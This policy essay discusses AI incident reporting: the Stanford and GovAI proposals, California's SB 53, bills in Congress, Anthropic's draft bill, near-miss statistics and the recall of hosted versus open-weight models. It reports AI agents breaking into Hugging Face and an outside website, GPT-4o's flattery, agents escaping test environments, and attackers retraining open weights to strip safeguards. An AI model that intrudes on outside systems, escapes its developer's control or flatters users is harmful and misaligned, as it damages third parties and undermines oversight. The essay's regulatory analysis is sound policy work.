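Gailmard and colleagues, at Stanford University, see adverse event reporting as a way to learn about AI harms that pre-release tests cannot anticipate. Developers know far more than regulators about how their models behave, and lawmakers have trouble telling speculative harms from real ones. A reporting system reduces both problems and initially needs less money and staff than licensing.

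Designers of an incident reporting system must decide which events to include, what information to require, who reports, how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties and protections apply. The Stanford researchers recommend two tiers. Developers would have to report a short, precisely defined list of severe events, while they and others could report lesser harms voluntarily. The researchers argue that if the mandatory list is too broad or vague, companies will comply only superficially or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

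GovAI's brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined how other industries report incidents, defines near misses as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, a requirement that developers preserve records, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and follow-up to check that developers fix the faults and share the lessons. It proposes a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences.

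California's SB 53 shows the danger of a short list of severe events. Its list is precise, but it did not cover the most serious AI incident of the summer. The Stanford warning about vague duties is also sound, because a developer that runs millions of tests will see so many events that could have caused harm under some circumstances that nobody could read reports on all of them.

The two proposals are easier to reconcile if the list defines events by what the model did rather than by how much damage followed. "An agent entered an outside organisation's systems without permission" is about as precise as "a patient needed a liver transplant". That definition would cover Hugging Face, the German website and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and nobody would have to judge how close each event came to catastrophe. Theft of a model's weights belongs on the list for the same reason. SB 53's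 clause on weights makes a theft reportable only once someone has been hurt, although the theft itself puts the model beyond its developer's control.

Safe harbours are harder to judge. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write as little as possible, and California sued OpenAI after it had published its own account. But a promise not to prosecute could protect a developer that ignored warnings for months. One compromise is to protect companies from being penalised for reporting promptly, but keep them liable for careless conduct that led to the incident.

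### Proposals in Congress since October

Calls for AI developers to report to the federal government grew before and after the elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five leading developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). The companies are not legally required to comply. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed mandatory incident reporting, enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.

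On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which comes closer to Hassett's comparison than the June order did. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, whereas a drug company can't start selling a drug merely because the FDA is late. The review also covers only a few dangers, so reviewers would have had no reason to look for the flattery in GPT-4o.

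Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require developers to test models, report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular outside evaluation. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

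Anthropic's draft reverses the FDA's burden of proof, which matters most when tests find nothing. Suppose 3,000 independent tests show no serious failure, so a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 remains possible. An FDA-style regulator that considers this rate too high can refuse approval until the company does more tests. Under the draft, the government would have to prove the danger to a judge, and clean tests would give it little evidence. Poor testing would therefore make a model harder to block. The duty to test and the outside evaluators would partly offset this, if the evaluators have enough access to do thorough work.

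Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. A new bipartisan caucus plans to examine the causes of AI incidents and brief Congress on them.

These bills are unlikely to become law. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the president can veto what passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies possible areas of agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. State laws are likely to set the rules for some time.

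### When the first serious event is a catastrophe

Drug regulators can learn from the first few injuries in time to prevent others, but an AI system that shut down a power grid or helped someone make a biological weapon could do its worst damage in the first recognised case.

Hinton compares the Hugging Face break-in to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and expects an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. His examples are an AI attack that causes a massive power failure and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He believes people would recover from such an event and then take the danger seriously. Learning from incident reports in this way would come after terrible harm, and it assumes that people can recover from the first catastrophe.

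Supporters of near-miss reporting reply that smaller failures will usually come first. How far this helps depends on how often an incident turns into a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that any one incident does. If incidents are independent, the chance that at least k lesser ones come before the first catastrophe is

(1 − q)^k

If 1 AI incident in 100 is catastrophic, there is a 90% chance that at least ten lesser incidents will happen before the first catastrophe. If 1 in 5 is catastrophic, the chance falls to 11%. Under-reporting further reduces the number of warnings regulators receive. At 1 in 100, an average of 99 lesser incidents precede the first catastrophe, so regulators would receive about ten reports even if developers reported only a tenth of them. At 1 in 5, the average is four, and regulators would most likely receive no reports at that reporting rate.

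Nobody knows q, and the record so far doesn't show that catastrophe is a remote possibility. Baker Botts observed in November that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had not caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. If Bonta's 80 incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the rule of three would put q below about 1 in 27. But they can't all have been equally dangerous, and several may have had the same cause. Future agents will also be more capable, so the same security lapse could do more damage.

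Near misses can be useful even without an estimate of q. A regulator needs a ratio, like the one behind Hy's law, to forecast how often a catastrophe will happen, but an engineer who finds an open route out of a test environment can close it without knowing how bad the next escape would have been. This works best when the near miss and the catastrophe would have the same cause. Developers can learn about isolating and monitoring agents from the break-in. They can learn little from it about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so they would need other warning signs for that risk.

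Someone also has to act on the warning. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters traced the hijacked German website to the same month, yet the tests continued until the attack in July. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine this. A duty to report in May would have given the evidence to people who had no stake in finishing the tests on time, which may be the best argument for including near misses in incident reporting.

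### Models that can be withdrawn and models that cannot

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and could probably shut it off within hours. This speed makes it more reasonable to release a hosted model while some uncertainty remains, as long as the possible harms build up slowly enough for someone to notice.

Shutting off a model does not undo what it has done, and an agent may already have stolen data or damaged another company's systems. The delay before anyone notices often matters more than the time it takes to respond. The Hugging Face attack had been over for a week when OpenAI acted to contain the agents responsible. A fast shutdown therefore does little good unless monitoring detects the harm while it is happening, and even good monitoring may be too slow for a harm that takes minutes.

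Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and they cannot recall it afterward. When a drug company recalls a pill, pharmacies return their stock and patients eventually use up what they have at home, but a copy of the weights works for as long as someone keeps it. The developer can remove the files from its website, warn users and publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. Carpenter and Ezell add that people who deploy open models often lack the compliance staff and procedures through which a regulator could supervise them.

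Governments can limit their own use of such models. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from American government devices, but it would not affect copies held outside the government.

Developers can't withdraw open weights once they are published, so tests before release have to rule out more than they do for a hosted model. A developer could gather better evidence by hosting the model for several months, collecting incident reports, and publishing the weights only if nothing serious turned up. The hosted period would be something like a large trial with real users that the developer could still stop.

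That trial would leave out people who later download the weights, though. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which users of the hosted version could not do. Before publication, testers would have to modify copies of the model as a determined attacker would and see what the altered copies can do.
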